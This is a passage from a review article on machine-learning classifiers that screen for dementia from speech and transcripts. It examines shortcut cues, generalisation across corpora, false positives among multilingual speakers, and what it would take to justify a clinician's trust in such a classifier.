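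Phelps and colleagues retrained BERT each time, so their experiment shows that the summaries contain useful information, but not that BERT uses meaning when the original transcripts offer easier cues.

### Editing transcripts for a frozen classifier

Novikova (2021), in *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer's Disease from Text*, trained BERT on the ADReSS training transcripts, then edited only the test transcripts, without retraining the model. One edit deleted every "uh" and "um". Others deleted words for the people, places, objects and actions in the picture that speakers were describing. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

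| Words deleted | Patients correct, of 24 | Controls correct, of 24 | Labelled "dementia", of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Fillers | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Objects | 22 | 14 | 32 |
| People, places, objects and actions | 23 | 16 | 31 |

Deleting the fillers didn't change any of these totals. The retraining experiments described earlier showed that BERT didn't need fillers, and this one suggests that it didn't rely on them much even when they were available. Its scores could have changed slightly without crossing the threshold.

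BERT was sensitive to missing clinical information in Novikova's experiment, although Novikova also concludes that it isn't sensitive enough, because deleting all four kinds of content lowered accuracy only from 83% to 81%. The deletion raised the number of people labelled "dementia" from 22 to 31, which is the direction a clinician would expect. Accuracy fell so little because this shift corrected four patients and misclassified five controls.

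Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, replaced the human test transcripts with automatic ones. Their classifier got 42 of 48 people right both times, but eight of its predicted labels changed, seven of them towards dementia. To find out what a classifier responds to, researchers need to report changes in its scores and labels as well as its accuracy.

Kang and colleagues then edited stopwords, which are very common words, mostly function words. They made up 58% of the text. Removing them in steps of 10% gradually moved the average score towards dementia, but never across the threshold. Removing the same number of other words did move it across. Removing all the stopwords also cuts a 100-word description to about 42 words, so this edit alone can't separate the effect of function words from that of length. Replacing the stopwords with other words kept the length constant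 and gave a similar result, which suggests that function words have some influence of their own. The experiment can't show whether "the" matters more than "he", because both are stopwords.

Words for things in the picture, such as "cookie" and "sink", had more influence per word, but Kang and colleagues had to remove 70% of them before the average score crossed the threshold. They suggest that sentence length or the way words combine may also matter.

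Researchers can't tell how an edit will affect a classifier from how much it changes a measured feature. In an example from *Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power* (2019), one vocabulary measure fell by more than half without changing the label, while a small change in a grammatical measure accompanied a misclassification.

### A test for length, fillers and "the"

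None of these experiments keeps the classifier frozen while cutting transcripts to equal length, inserting fillers into controls' speech or swapping one determiner for another. Zhu and colleagues came closest, moving controls towards a "dementia" classification mostly by adding pauses.

Researchers would use only picture descriptions, one per person, with the examiner's words removed. They would train the classifier with perhaps 20 random seeds, freeze each trained version and edit the transcripts of new speakers. For each speaker, they would calculate how much the edit changes the log-odds of dementia, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.

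Every edit needs a comparison edit that alters a similar number of words in similar places but leaves the cue alone, because unusual text can disturb a network whatever the change:

effect of the cue = change from the cue edit − change from the comparison edit

Suppose four extra "uh"s raise a control's log-odds by 0.6, and four extra "now"s in the same places raise it by 0.5. Then only 0.1 of the 0.6 increase is specific to "uh".

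| Edit | What it leaves alone | Expected change if the classifier uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Join neighbouring utterances | Every word | Towards "control" |
| Cut material that adds no new content | Everything the speaker reports about the picture | Towards "dementia" |
| Insert "uh" into controls' speech | Every original word | Towards "dementia" |
| Replace "the" with "this" | Nouns, word count and number of determiners | Towards "dementia" |
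| Replace "the boy" with "he" | The rest of the sentence | Towards "dementia" |

These predictions assume that the 2018 study correctly identified the cues its network used. If a classifier ignores a cue, editing that cue should have no more effect than the comparison edit.

Testing for dependence on length requires two edits to the transcripts, because utterance length and total length are different cues. Joining utterances tests for dependence on utterance length without changing any words. Cutting every transcript to its first 50 words would equalise total length, but it would also remove items in the picture that a speaker mentions later, such as the sink. Researchers should therefore compare cuts of equal size that remove mentions of many picture items with cuts that remove mentions of few. If only the number of items lost affects the classifier's output, the classifier is responding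 to content.

Researchers should test "uh" and "um" separately. Controls in ADReSS said "um" more than patients did, so inserting "um" might lower the dementia score while inserting "uh" raises it. A test that mixed the two could miss both effects. Researchers should also delete fillers from patients' speech, which is predicted to change the score in the opposite direction from inserting them.

The last two edits in the table test whether the classifier responds to the loss of "the" or the loss of nouns. If replacing "the" with "this" has no effect but using "he" raises the score, the classifier is responding to the change from nouns to pronouns, which has a clearer clinical rationale. If replacing "the" with "this" is enough to raise the score, the classifier depends on "the", which a healthy speaker could easily replace. "This" may sound odd in some sentences, so researchers should repeat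 the test with "that".

They should then retrain the classifier without the cue and compare the results.

| Frozen classifier's scores change? | Accuracy falls after retraining? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It uses the cue, and other cues can't fully replace it |
| Yes | No | It uses the cue but could do without it |
| No | No | The cue matters little |
| No | Yes | Removing the cue probably damaged something else |

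A classifier in the second row is the easiest to improve, because developers can remove the cue with little loss. For BERT on the Cookie Theft task, the evidence so far puts fillers in the third row. The 2018 network could be different. Mahajan and Baths rebuilt it, so researchers could run the same edits on a copy.

Even a clear effect wouldn't prove that the cue is a shortcut, since a classifier that depends on "uh" could still be using a marker of the disease.

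Testing only utterance length, filler words and function words can also miss other shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model looks through training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a rule that a computer can check. A second model then edits texts to test these patterns. For dementia transcripts, the first model might suggest "starts with 'and'" or "contains 'okay'". The method works only with text, so it would not find a hiss in the recording.

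The small size of ADReSS is less of a problem for editing tests than for comparing accuracies. On its 48 test speakers, Kurdi's BERT model had a macro-F1 of 0.746, with an uncertainty range from 0.614 to 0.854, so a difference of a few points between two classifiers is little evidence that one is better. An editing test compares the classifier's output for each speaker before and after the edit. If the effect of an edit varied between speakers with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the average effect over 48 people would have a margin of error of only about 0.14.

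## Do the cues hold in other clinics, tasks and languages?

Editing transcripts can show that a classifier depends on a cue, but not whether the cue would still work in other clinics, tasks or languages. To find that out, researchers need recordings from several sources. In leave-one-corpus-out testing, they train the classifier on all but one corpus and test it on the one left out, repeating this until each corpus has been left out once.

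Suppose three clinics pool their recordings. At clinic A, one transcriber wrote down every "uh" the patients said, while another left out every "uh" the controls said. If researchers split the pooled recordings at random, clinic A's recordings end up in both the training and test data, so a classifier can score higher by counting "uh". If they train on clinics A and B and test on clinic C, learning this difference between transcribers doesn't improve the score.

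The method finds cues that work only in particular corpora, but it can't detect a shortcut that every corpus shares. If patients are older than controls in every corpus, a cue that reflects only age will pass the test. A real marker of dementia can also fail if it depends on the task.

Some classifiers do worse than chance on the held-out corpus. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to rank healthy people as more impaired than patients, so whatever it learned elsewhere is reversed in that corpus.

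### Which measures changed direction?

*Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* applied this method to four corpora with 663 speakers.

| Corpus | Language | Task | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | Mandarin | Picture description, fluency, conversation | 116 |
| Pitt | English | Cookie Theft | 291 |
| TAUKADIAL | Mandarin | Connected speech | 169 |
| Chou | Mandarin | Picture description | 87 |

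The researchers calculated 70 measures of speech and language, then compared healthy speakers with a single group of people who had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or another cognitive impairment. On 59 of the measures, the impaired group scored higher in at least one corpus and lower in at least one other.

We would expect about as many reversals if none of the measures were linked to impairment. Each would have a 1 in 8 chance of pointing the same way in four independent corpora (2 × ½⁴), so about 61 of the 70 would change direction. The count also includes tiny differences on either side of zero. It would be more informative if it included only measures that differ clearly in one direction in one corpus and clearly in the opposite direction in another.

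Pronouns and function words each made up a larger share of impaired speakers' words in all four corpora. The ratio of content words to function words was lower in all four, which is largely the same finding. The share of silence was higher among impaired speakers in three corpora but lower in NCMMSC. Speech rate, measured in characters, was higher among impaired speakers in NCMMSC and Pitt and lower in the other two.

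Editing of the recordings probably explains the silence result. *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same NCMMSC challenge and mentions that pauses had already been removed from its recordings. Any silence left in them reflects what the editing missed as much as how people spoke. The editing can't explain the speech rate result in Pitt, though.

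The share of pronouns can be a more stable measure than pause length, even though a long pause looks more like a symptom of dementia. Pause measurements depend on the microphone, the loudness threshold and any editing of the recording, but these usually leave the pronouns intact.

The function-word result is stronger evidence for pronouns as a cue than for "the". Three of the four corpora are in Mandarin, which has no articles, so a loss of "the" couldn't offset a rise in pronouns there. Consistency across four corpora is also weak evidence by itself, since a measure with no real effect would rise in all four 1 time in 16. Other evidence for pronouns includes the ADReSS comparison and a study of public figures' speech over time that *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* describes. But the small Bengali study found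 that patients used fewer pronouns, so the pattern may not hold in every language.

The evidence on length is mixed. The same review describes research in which token count and phrase length were among the most stable predictors across several datasets. In the four-corpus study, a classifier given only transcript length and recording duration averaged an AUC of 0.580 on held-out corpora (95% interval 0.458 to 0.694). The researchers call this negligible, and it may be, but a classifier given all 70 measures did worse, at 0.538. Neither result is much evidence about words per utterance, which depends more on the transcriber.

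There is less evidence on fillers. Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model on Pitt and a collection of interviews, with and without the Pitt transcripts' codes for fillers, repetitions and corrections. Leaving out the codes lowered macro-F1 by 0.01 on Pitt and 0.02 on the interviews, about as much as the results varied between training runs.

The four-corpus study also has only one English corpus, Pitt, so a difference between Pitt and the others could come from the language, the recordings or the patients. Pooling all levels of impairment makes such a difference harder to explain. The impaired speakers in Chou have mild cognitive impairment, while those in Pitt have dementia, and a measure could change direction as the disease progresses.

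### One average, four very different results

The researchers also tested XLM-R, a neural language model trained on text in many languages, and wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for audio. They kept both networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the numbers each produced.

| Held-out corpus | AUC from text | AUC from sound |
|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | 0.520 | 0.462 |
| Pitt | 0.739 | 0.502 |
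| TAUKADIAL | about 0.85 | 0.835 |
| Chou | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Average | 0.769 | 0.688 |

If a hospital's recordings resembled NCMMSC, the text classifier would do little better than guessing, despite its fairly good average performance. The NCMMSC recordings do contain useful information, since a speech model that Cui and colleagues trained on them sorted new speakers into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups with 86% accuracy. The text classifier therefore seems to fail because it was trained on other corpora.

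The result for Chou is suspiciously good for people with only mild impairment. Chou and TAUKADIAL may share speakers, which would be worth checking, since both have exactly three recordings per person (261 from 87 people and 507 from 169). The researchers added the corpus name to each speaker's ID, so anyone who appeared in both would count as two people. The two corpora may instead be similar in other ways. But if they do share speakers, both scores are too high, which would leave only the other two corpora, where the average for text is 0.63.

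One of the study's several controls was a classifier that used only information such as age and gender. Its average AUC was 0.469, so a rule about age or gender learned on three corpora didn't help on the fourth. Another control used only the name of the corpus. Its AUC was exactly 0.500 and couldn't have been anything else, because everyone in the held-out corpus has the same corpus name and so gets the same score.

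The researchers also trained a classifier on the interpretable measures to identify which corpus a sample came from, and it scored 0.899. The corpora are therefore easy to tell apart, which gives a dementia classifier plenty of opportunity to learn habits specific to one corpus, but this result doesn't show that the text classifier did so.

### Can noisier recordings train a better classifier?

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on five versions of the Pitt picture descriptions and tested them on the independent Lu corpus. Training on the original recordings gave the best result (macro-F1 0.745), even though the silent stretches in those recordings contain a known shortcut.

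Both findings can be true, because a classifier can use a shortcut that inflates its score on one corpus and still have learned other, useful cues. Suppose a classifier adds two points for the background noise in Pitt patients' recordings and up to three for signs of dementia in the speech. No recording in the Lu corpus has the Pitt noise, so no one there gets those two points. The classifier still ranks people by their speech, although its threshold may be wrong for the new corpus.

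Sun and colleagues' network may also have made little use of the noise, since denoising hardly changed its score on Pitt itself.

Denoising can also change the speech itself. Sun and colleagues asked Kimi-Audio, a general audio model, to classify the speakers without further training. Its F1 score was 0.67 for patients and 0.66 for controls on the original recordings, but 0.73 for patients and 0.45 for controls on the denoised versions. The model had no labelled examples from which to learn that noise went with dementia in Pitt, so losing that shortcut is unlikely to explain the change. Denoising apparently altered the speech in a way that led the model to classify more healthy people as patients.

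Part of the loss from denoising comes from a mismatch between training and test data. The team denoised the Pitt training recordings with each of five programs. In every case, the classifier did better on Lu recordings denoised with the same program than on unprocessed ones, but it did best when neither set was denoised.

The ranking of the datasets is much less certain. With 56 Lu recordings, an accuracy of about 75% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. A classifier trained on ADReSSo, which is smaller and denoised, scored 0.743 on one denoised version of Lu, almost the same as the best result. The clearest comparison is between the original and denoised Pitt recordings, because they come from the same people. ADReSS also differs in size and choice of speakers, so its weaker transfer can't be attributed to denoising alone.

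In a second paper from the same group, *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) divided the Lu recordings into 74 clips. A classifier with a fixed speech network classified 68.9% of the clips correctly after training on ADReSS and 58.1% after training on Pitt. When they also adjusted the speech network during training, the order reversed, with 50.0% for ADReSS and 63.5% for Pitt. They don't say which version of the Pitt recordings they used. Whether training on cleaner, better-matched data such as ADReSS helps on a new corpus seems to depend a good deal on the network.

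### Matching the groups and adding more data

Matching patients and controls is the simplest way to deal with a known confounder, but it discards data. ADReSS keeps only 156 of the 552 picture descriptions. Matching also did not prevent a large drop in accuracy on new recordings, since the network that scored 50.0% on the Lu clips had scored 84.4% on ADReSS.

Matching doesn't always remove the difference it targets, either. When Sheng and colleagues balanced their data, the performance gap between men and women shrank from 0.152 to 0.102 in a collection of interviews but remained in the Pitt corpus.

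Another approach is to train on several corpora. Jiang and colleagues did this with Pitt, the Carolinas Conversation Collection (interviews) and SLaCAD (mostly autobiographical stories). They report results for different combinations, so readers can compare training with and without the corpus used for testing.

| Training data | Macro-F1 on Pitt | On Carolinas | On SLaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt only | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
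| The two corpora not used for testing | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Training on all three corpora worked best, and the team concludes that they complement one another. But most of the gain came from including the test corpus in the training data. When the test corpus was left out, adding another corpus to Pitt raised the score by only 0.04 to 0.07. A clinic would therefore do better to collect its own labelled recordings than to rely on someone else's. The SLaCAD figures are very rough, since the corpus has only nine transcripts from patients and about a fifth of the data was used for testing.

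Including the target language in the training data also seems to matter. In *Forgotten Words*, Floresca, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people translate 2,000 DementiaBank transcripts into Filipino, keeping the hesitations and repetitions. BERT trained on the English versions had a macro-F1 of 0.952 in English but 0.455 in Filipino. It labelled most of the Filipino transcripts as dementia, so in a clinic it would wrongly flag many healthy people.

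XLM-R, also trained only on the English transcripts, scored 0.936 in Filipino. When the team trained on both languages, all four neural networks reached about 0.97 on the combined data. These figures are probably too high. Each English-trained network was trained on 90% of the English transcripts and then tested on Filipino translations of all of them, so most of the test cases were translations of its training texts. Floresca and colleagues also don't report keeping a speaker's transcripts, or a transcript and its translation, on the same side of the split. The experiment is good evidence that BERT fails in a language it wasn't trained on, but weak evidence that XLM-R would work for Filipino patients, because the experiment used none of their own speech.

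### Reweighting, selecting and combining

If researchers can't get data from the new clinic, they can try to make better use of what they have. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, gives more weight in training to whichever corpus the classifier currently handles worst. After each round, the weight of corpus c changes as follows:

new weight = old weight × exp(0.1 × loss on corpus c)

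The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose two corpora start with equal weights, and their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.5. After 100 rounds, the corpus with the higher loss has 88% of the weight.

In the four-corpus study, GroupDRO did slightly worse than ordinary training. The average AUC for text fell from 0.769 to 0.766, and the AUC on NCMMSC fell from 0.520 to 0.504. GroupDRO can only rebalance the corpora it trains on, and when NCMMSC is the test corpus, the training data may contain nothing similar.

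The researchers had more success with a short list of measures. In each round, they ranked 24 interpretable measures by average AUC on the three training corpora and built a classifier from the top four.

| Measures used | Average AUC | Worst corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 0.538 | 0.395 |
| All 24 | 0.521 | 0.418 |
| Four at random | 0.542 | 0.195 |
| Four with the smallest p-values | 0.506 | 0.363 |
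| Four with the best average AUC | 0.629 | 0.588 |

Choosing measures by statistical significance was no better than choosing them at random. One large corpus can make a p-value tiny, while the average AUC favours measures that work in several. With the random choice, a reversal lowered the AUC to 0.195, meaning that the classifier ranked a healthy person as more impaired than a patient about four times out of five.

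The researchers describe the chosen measures as robust "anchors", but the procedure doesn't require a measure's link with dementia to have the same direction in every corpus. Only the share of pronouns made the top four in every round. Silence made it in three, even though the direction of its link changes between corpora. It was missing only when NCMMSC was the test corpus, the one round where the training data would have given the wrong direction for it. That may have been luck, because the link had the same direction in all three training corpora.

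Finally, they combined the four-measure score with the text score:

combined score = α × four-measure score + (1 − α) × text score

With α = 0.5, the average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.785. With α = 0.75, the AUC on NCMMSC rose from 0.520 to 0.615, but performance fell somewhat on Chou, where the text classifier was already nearly perfect. The gain on NCMMSC is promising but could still be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.004 to 0.195. A new clinic also wouldn't know which α to choose, because 0.5 gives the best average and 0.75 gives the best result on NCMMSC, the hardest corpus.

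### Adapting to a clinic without diagnoses

A new clinic may have plenty of recordings but no confirmed diagnoses. Sun, Chandra and colleagues alternated between two ways of training on unlabelled Lu clips. In adversarial training, a second classifier is trained to identify which corpus a recording came from, while the speech classifier learns to diagnose dementia and to make the corpus as hard as possible to identify. In self-training, the speech classifier labels the new clips, then trains on its most confident labels as if they were correct.

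After adaptation, the accuracy of one network trained on Pitt rose from 58.1% to 87.5% on Lu and fell from 70.7% to 67.6% on Pitt. The two Lu figures appear to come from different test sets. 58.1% fits 43 correct out of 74 clips, while 87.5% fits 14 out of 16, because the team used most of the Lu clips for adaptation. With only 16 clips, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. Those clips may also have been easier than the rest. To measure the gain properly, the team would need to test the original classifier on the same 16 clips.

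Some clips came from the same recording, and Sun and colleagues don't say whether they kept these together. Self-training is also risky in a clinic because a classifier that starts with a confident mistake, such as treating an unfamiliar accent as dementia, will train on that mistake.

### Removing what the network learned about gender

If researchers know the confounder, they can try to remove it from the network. Sheng and colleagues trained two copies of BERT, one to detect dementia and one to recognise the gender of healthy speakers. They recorded which weights changed most in each copy, then set some of the gender-related weights to zero in the dementia classifier. One version zeroed only the weights that had changed a lot in both copies, and another zeroed those that had changed a lot only in the gender copy.

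To test this, they made gender misleading on purpose. In one set-up, dementia was five times as common among men as among women in the training data, and the test data reversed this. With equal numbers of men and women, and dementia in half of all speakers, 83% of men and 17% of women in the training data had dementia. A classifier that learned to associate male speakers with dementia would wrongly flag many healthy men in the test data.

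The difference in false-alarm rate between the sexes fell from 0.23 to 0.03 after the team removed 10% of the weights, choosing ones that mattered for both tasks. Overall performance fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

However, Sheng and colleagues present this as an example, and not every setting worked as well. Removing even a few weights from the layer that turns words into numbers could change performance drastically. To create such skewed groups from 290 Pitt speakers, they also had to reuse many transcripts, which they acknowledge weakens the results.

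The method requires a label for the confounder, so it can't remove one that nobody has recorded. The team says the method could handle confounders with more than two categories, such as the clinic or the transcriber, but tested only gender. Utterance length would be harder to handle because it varies continuously and may be partly a symptom of dementia.

### Do newer speech models generalise better?

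Cui and colleagues used Kimi-Audio to build a detector that classifies a recording and writes an explanation. They trained it on ADReSS, NCMMSC and one task from their own Beijing dataset, in which people talk about their family, hobbies and health. They then tested it on the other three Beijing tasks, using 52 people who weren't in the training data, and compared it with models trained on each task separately.

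| Beijing task | Trained on that task | Trained on other tasks and corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Family party picture | 50.7% | 55.0% |
| Cookie Theft | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Naming animals | 55.3% | 53.8% |

The model had to choose between three groups (healthy, mild impairment and dementia-level impairment), so its scores are better than they look beside the two-group results. Matching a model trained specifically for the task is encouraging, but the gains amount to one or two people out of 52. The tasks also weren't entirely new to the model, since ADReSS consists of English descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture and NCMMSC includes picture descriptions and verbal fluency.

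Combining several tasks helped more. The jointly trained model was 70.0% accurate when it classified each person on all four Beijing tasks and took a vote, compared with 63.0% on its best single task. The same vote among separately trained models was 63.4% accurate. A cue that misleads the model in one task may not mislead it in the others, so voting can correct some mistakes, but each patient has to complete four tasks.

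All the Beijing recordings came from the same phone app, and screening test scores, not clinical diagnoses, determined each person's group. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they had no fully independent group of patients to test. Their model has worked across different tasks within one project, but its performance at a hospital that contributed no training data is still unknown.

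## How far should a clinician trust such a classifier?

A classifier that relies on utterance length, filler words and function words will tend to misclassify particular kinds of people. Two invented speakers describing the Cookie Theft picture can illustrate this.

The first is a retired teacher with early Alzheimer's disease. "The little boy is standing on the stool and reaching for the cookie jar," she says, "and the little girl is standing by the stool and reaching for the cookies." She talks for two minutes, returns to the boy twice and never mentions the water on the floor. Her utterances are long, she hardly ever says "uh", and she uses "the" with nearly every noun. A classifier that uses the cues Karlekar and colleagues described would probably classify her as healthy, as their network did with one patient's long utterance.

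The second is a healthy man who grew up speaking Urdu. He understands the picture but has to search for the English words: "Uh, he is taking, um, from the box." The same classifier would probably flag him.

The man may face unnecessary tests and months of worry. The teacher may lose more, because she could miss the possible benefits of early detection. *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment* lists several, including finding reversible causes, stopping harmful medicines, supporting carers and starting drugs that may work best early on. If her doctor had planned to refer her but decides not to because of the result, she would have been better off without the test.

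### Who gets the wrong answer more often?

The best evidence on second-language speakers comes from *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026). The study compared healthy people who spoke only English with healthy people who also spoke Somali, Chinese or one of several languages common in Britain's South Asian communities. Everyone took CognoMemory, an online test in which a virtual agent asks 14 questions, and answered in English.

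| Healthy group | People | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English only, older | 56 | 16% |
| English only, younger | 163 | 12% |
| Somali | 54 | 37% |
| Chinese | 47 | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 35% |

Overall, the classifiers flagged 33% of the multilingual speakers and 13% of the others. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the four multilingual groups could easily be, because each group had only about 50 people.

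Speech recognition errors don't seem to explain the gap. The recogniser that supplied the transcripts got 37% to 43% of words wrong for the multilingual groups and 39% for healthy English-only speakers. Noise in the community centres where the team recruited multilingual speakers probably doesn't explain it either, because classifiers that used only sound showed no significant gap.

The content of the answers may matter more. Two of the questions that produced a gap asked about recent news and the speaker's school. South Asian speakers often mentioned places such as Pakistan and Lahore, and place names were also prominent in the answers of people with dementia. A classifier that links place names with dementia could therefore misclassify a healthy speaker who says where she went to school. Pahar and colleagues could test this by swapping the place names and running the classifiers again.

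The true gap could be larger, because the classifiers tested on each multilingual group had trained on other members of that group, all of them healthy. That should have made them less likely to flag such speakers. The team also trained classifiers on the Pitt corpus and tested them on CognoMemory's Cookie Theft answers. These classifiers flagged about 42% of healthy multilingual speakers and 30% of healthy English-only speakers.

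This study does not measure how often the classifiers miss dementia in multilingual people, because the team could recruit only healthy multilingual participants. Those with cognitive impairment did not know enough English to complete the test.

Evidence on age and education is weaker. In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks to sort people into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups. They averaged the percentage of people classified correctly in each group, so guessing would score about 33%. The average was about 46% for people over 80 and 77% to 83% for younger people.

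The networks recognised only 12% and 14% of the over-80s with mild impairment. Those percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people tested in five training runs. Giving more weight in training to under-represented combinations of age and diagnosis raised one network's average for the over-80s from 46% to 59%, so developers can reduce at least part of the problem.

People with graduate degrees also had low averages, about 46% and 44%. Haghbin and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few graduates. Another possibility is that educated patients, like the retired teacher, can describe things fluently for longer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, partly because education was missing for 35% of people and the team estimated it from age, sex and language.

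Results for sex are inconsistent. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the audio of the Pitt recordings. These correctly classified 86% of healthy men but only 68% of healthy women. In the data, 66% of the women and 52% of the men were patients, so treating a female voice as a sign of dementia could slightly improve a classifier's accuracy. When the team balanced the groups, the gap shrank from 18 points to 13. But each test set then held only about 12 healthy women and 12 healthy men, so a 13-point gap amounts to one or two people. Haghbin and colleagues found only small differences, with slightly more false positives among men.

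Human judgement can have these problems too. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2025), listeners who judged recordings tended to rate some healthy men as sounding impaired.

Depression may matter as much as any of these factors, because it can cause memory complaints and is treatable. The Pitt data that Gulzar and colleagues used include only 10 healthy people with signs of depression, which is far too few to estimate how often a classifier would mistake depression for dementia.

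### What does a positive result mean?

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 5% of whom have dementia. The classifier has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of people with dementia) and 80% specificity (it clears 80% of people without it).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No dementia | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 people flagged have dementia, or about 17%. The general formula is:

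share of flagged people with dementia = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Here p is the prevalence, the share of people tested who have dementia. On ADReSS, where p is 50%, 80% of the people the same classifier flags would have dementia. A buyer could not tell from balanced accuracy or AUC that this share changes with prevalence, because neither metric depends on prevalence.

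A positive result still raises the probability of dementia from 5% to 17%, which could justify a longer test, and a negative result lowers it to 1.3%. The classifier would need a specificity of about 96% for half of the people it flags to have dementia.

How far to trust a flag also depends on whether the speaker is multilingual. If sensitivity is 80% for everyone and the false-positive rates are those from Pahar and colleagues, about 24% of flagged English-only speakers would have dementia, compared with only 11% of flagged multilingual speakers. These figures are rough because the classifiers also flagged people for mild impairment, and their sensitivity for multilingual speakers is unknown.

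The retired teacher's starting probability of dementia is much higher than 5%. If her doctor already thinks she has a 50% chance of dementia, a "healthy" result should lower that only to 20%, which is not low enough to justify cancelling a referral. Even 20% may be too low, since the classifier is probably worse than average at detecting dementia in talkative people.

### How much do small studies exaggerate?

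A classifier that correctly labels 38 of the 48 ADReSS test speakers has an accuracy of 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 88%. Its sensitivity and specificity are even less certain, because each is estimated from only 24 people.

Yuan and colleagues' best network correctly classified 23 of the 24 controls, a specificity of 96% (95% interval about 80% to 99%). At 5% prevalence, if we take the network's measured sensitivity of 83% as exact, the share of flagged people who have dementia could be anywhere from 18% to 86%, too wide a range for a clinic to plan its referrals.

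Published accuracies may also be too high on average. Larger training sets should make classifiers better or leave them unchanged, but Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, note that smaller studies tend to report higher accuracy, including those that detect Alzheimer's disease from speech. They blame overfitting, which includes adjusting a classifier until it suits a particular test set, and publication bias. Their model for a study of n people is:

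measured accuracy = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + random error

A is the accuracy that unlimited data would allow. The second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as n grows, because classifiers improve with more data. The third term is the boost from overfitting. The random error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The values from one of their simulations illustrate the effect (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45, and a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n). Suppose teams that study 50 people publish only accuracies above 80%, while teams that study 1,000 people publish everything.

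| | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72% | 77% |
| Average measured accuracy | 78% | 79% |
| Average published accuracy | 85% | 79% |

The small studies have better published results than the large ones, even though their classifiers are worse. These numbers are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how much real speech studies overstate their results.

Real studies show a similar contrast. Shankar and colleagues include a study of 42 people with 98% accuracy, while *The order in speech disorder* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and colleagues, 2025) lists a study of 8,779 people with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.77. The comparison is loose because the larger study looked for mild impairment in short sentences read aloud.

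*Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, a meta-analysis, provides some evidence for trusting these classifiers. It found a pooled sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 77%, with little sign of publication bias. But a test for publication bias can't detect overfitting. Many teams have tuned their classifiers on the same few public datasets, which could raise scores even if every team published all its results.

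### What would justify trust?

One view is that doctors can use a classifier without knowing which cues it relies on, as long as it predicts dementia accurately in the patients it will be used on. Doctors have used some drugs without knowing why they work. Showing that the classifier is accurate requires a large study of such patients, with diagnoses made by clinicians who haven't seen its output.

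In the data that Haghbin and colleagues used, every Mandarin recording came from someone with mild impairment, and both networks learned to give nearly all Mandarin speakers that label. This made them almost perfect for Mandarin speakers on the test set, but they would be useless in Taipei, where they would label nearly every Mandarin speaker as mildly impaired. Those data arguably should not have been treated as the population of use. But even after validating a classifier on its own patients, a clinic would have to keep repeating the validation, because populations, microphones and speech recognisers change.

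An overall error rate can also hide a problem in a small group. If a tenth of a clinic's healthy patients are multilingual, and the false-positive rate is 33% for them and 13% for everyone else, the overall rate is 15%.

Others want each cue to have a clinical rationale. Lindsay and colleagues lean toward this view when they object to counts of words like "cookie". Such a rationale requires evidence that the disease changes the cue, in people of similar age and schooling and in more than one task. The rationale also helps doctors predict when the classifier will fail. For example, if pauses reflect trouble finding words, they will also be common in people speaking a second language.

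But a good rationale doesn't prevent those failures. There are sound clinical reasons to link hesitation with dementia, but the Urdu speaker would still get the wrong result. A rationale is also easy to invent afterwards. Wen and colleagues, for example, proposed new clues to the disease that the change of task could explain. Strictly requiring a rationale would also exclude cues that work well but nobody understands yet.

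A third group wants a faithful explanation for each decision. A doctor who learns that the man's score came mostly from fillers could discount it, knowing that English is his second language. Such explanations must change when researchers edit the cue, and the saliency maps and written reasons tested so far often do not. Even a faithful explanation can mislead. The teacher's doctor might be reassured to learn, correctly, that the classifier passed her because she spoke in long utterances with full noun phrases.

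A clinician needs validation more than a rationale or an explanation, because neither of those shows how often the classifier is wrong. Rationales and explanations are most useful for patients unlike those in the validation study.

### Where do speech tests stand in late 2026?

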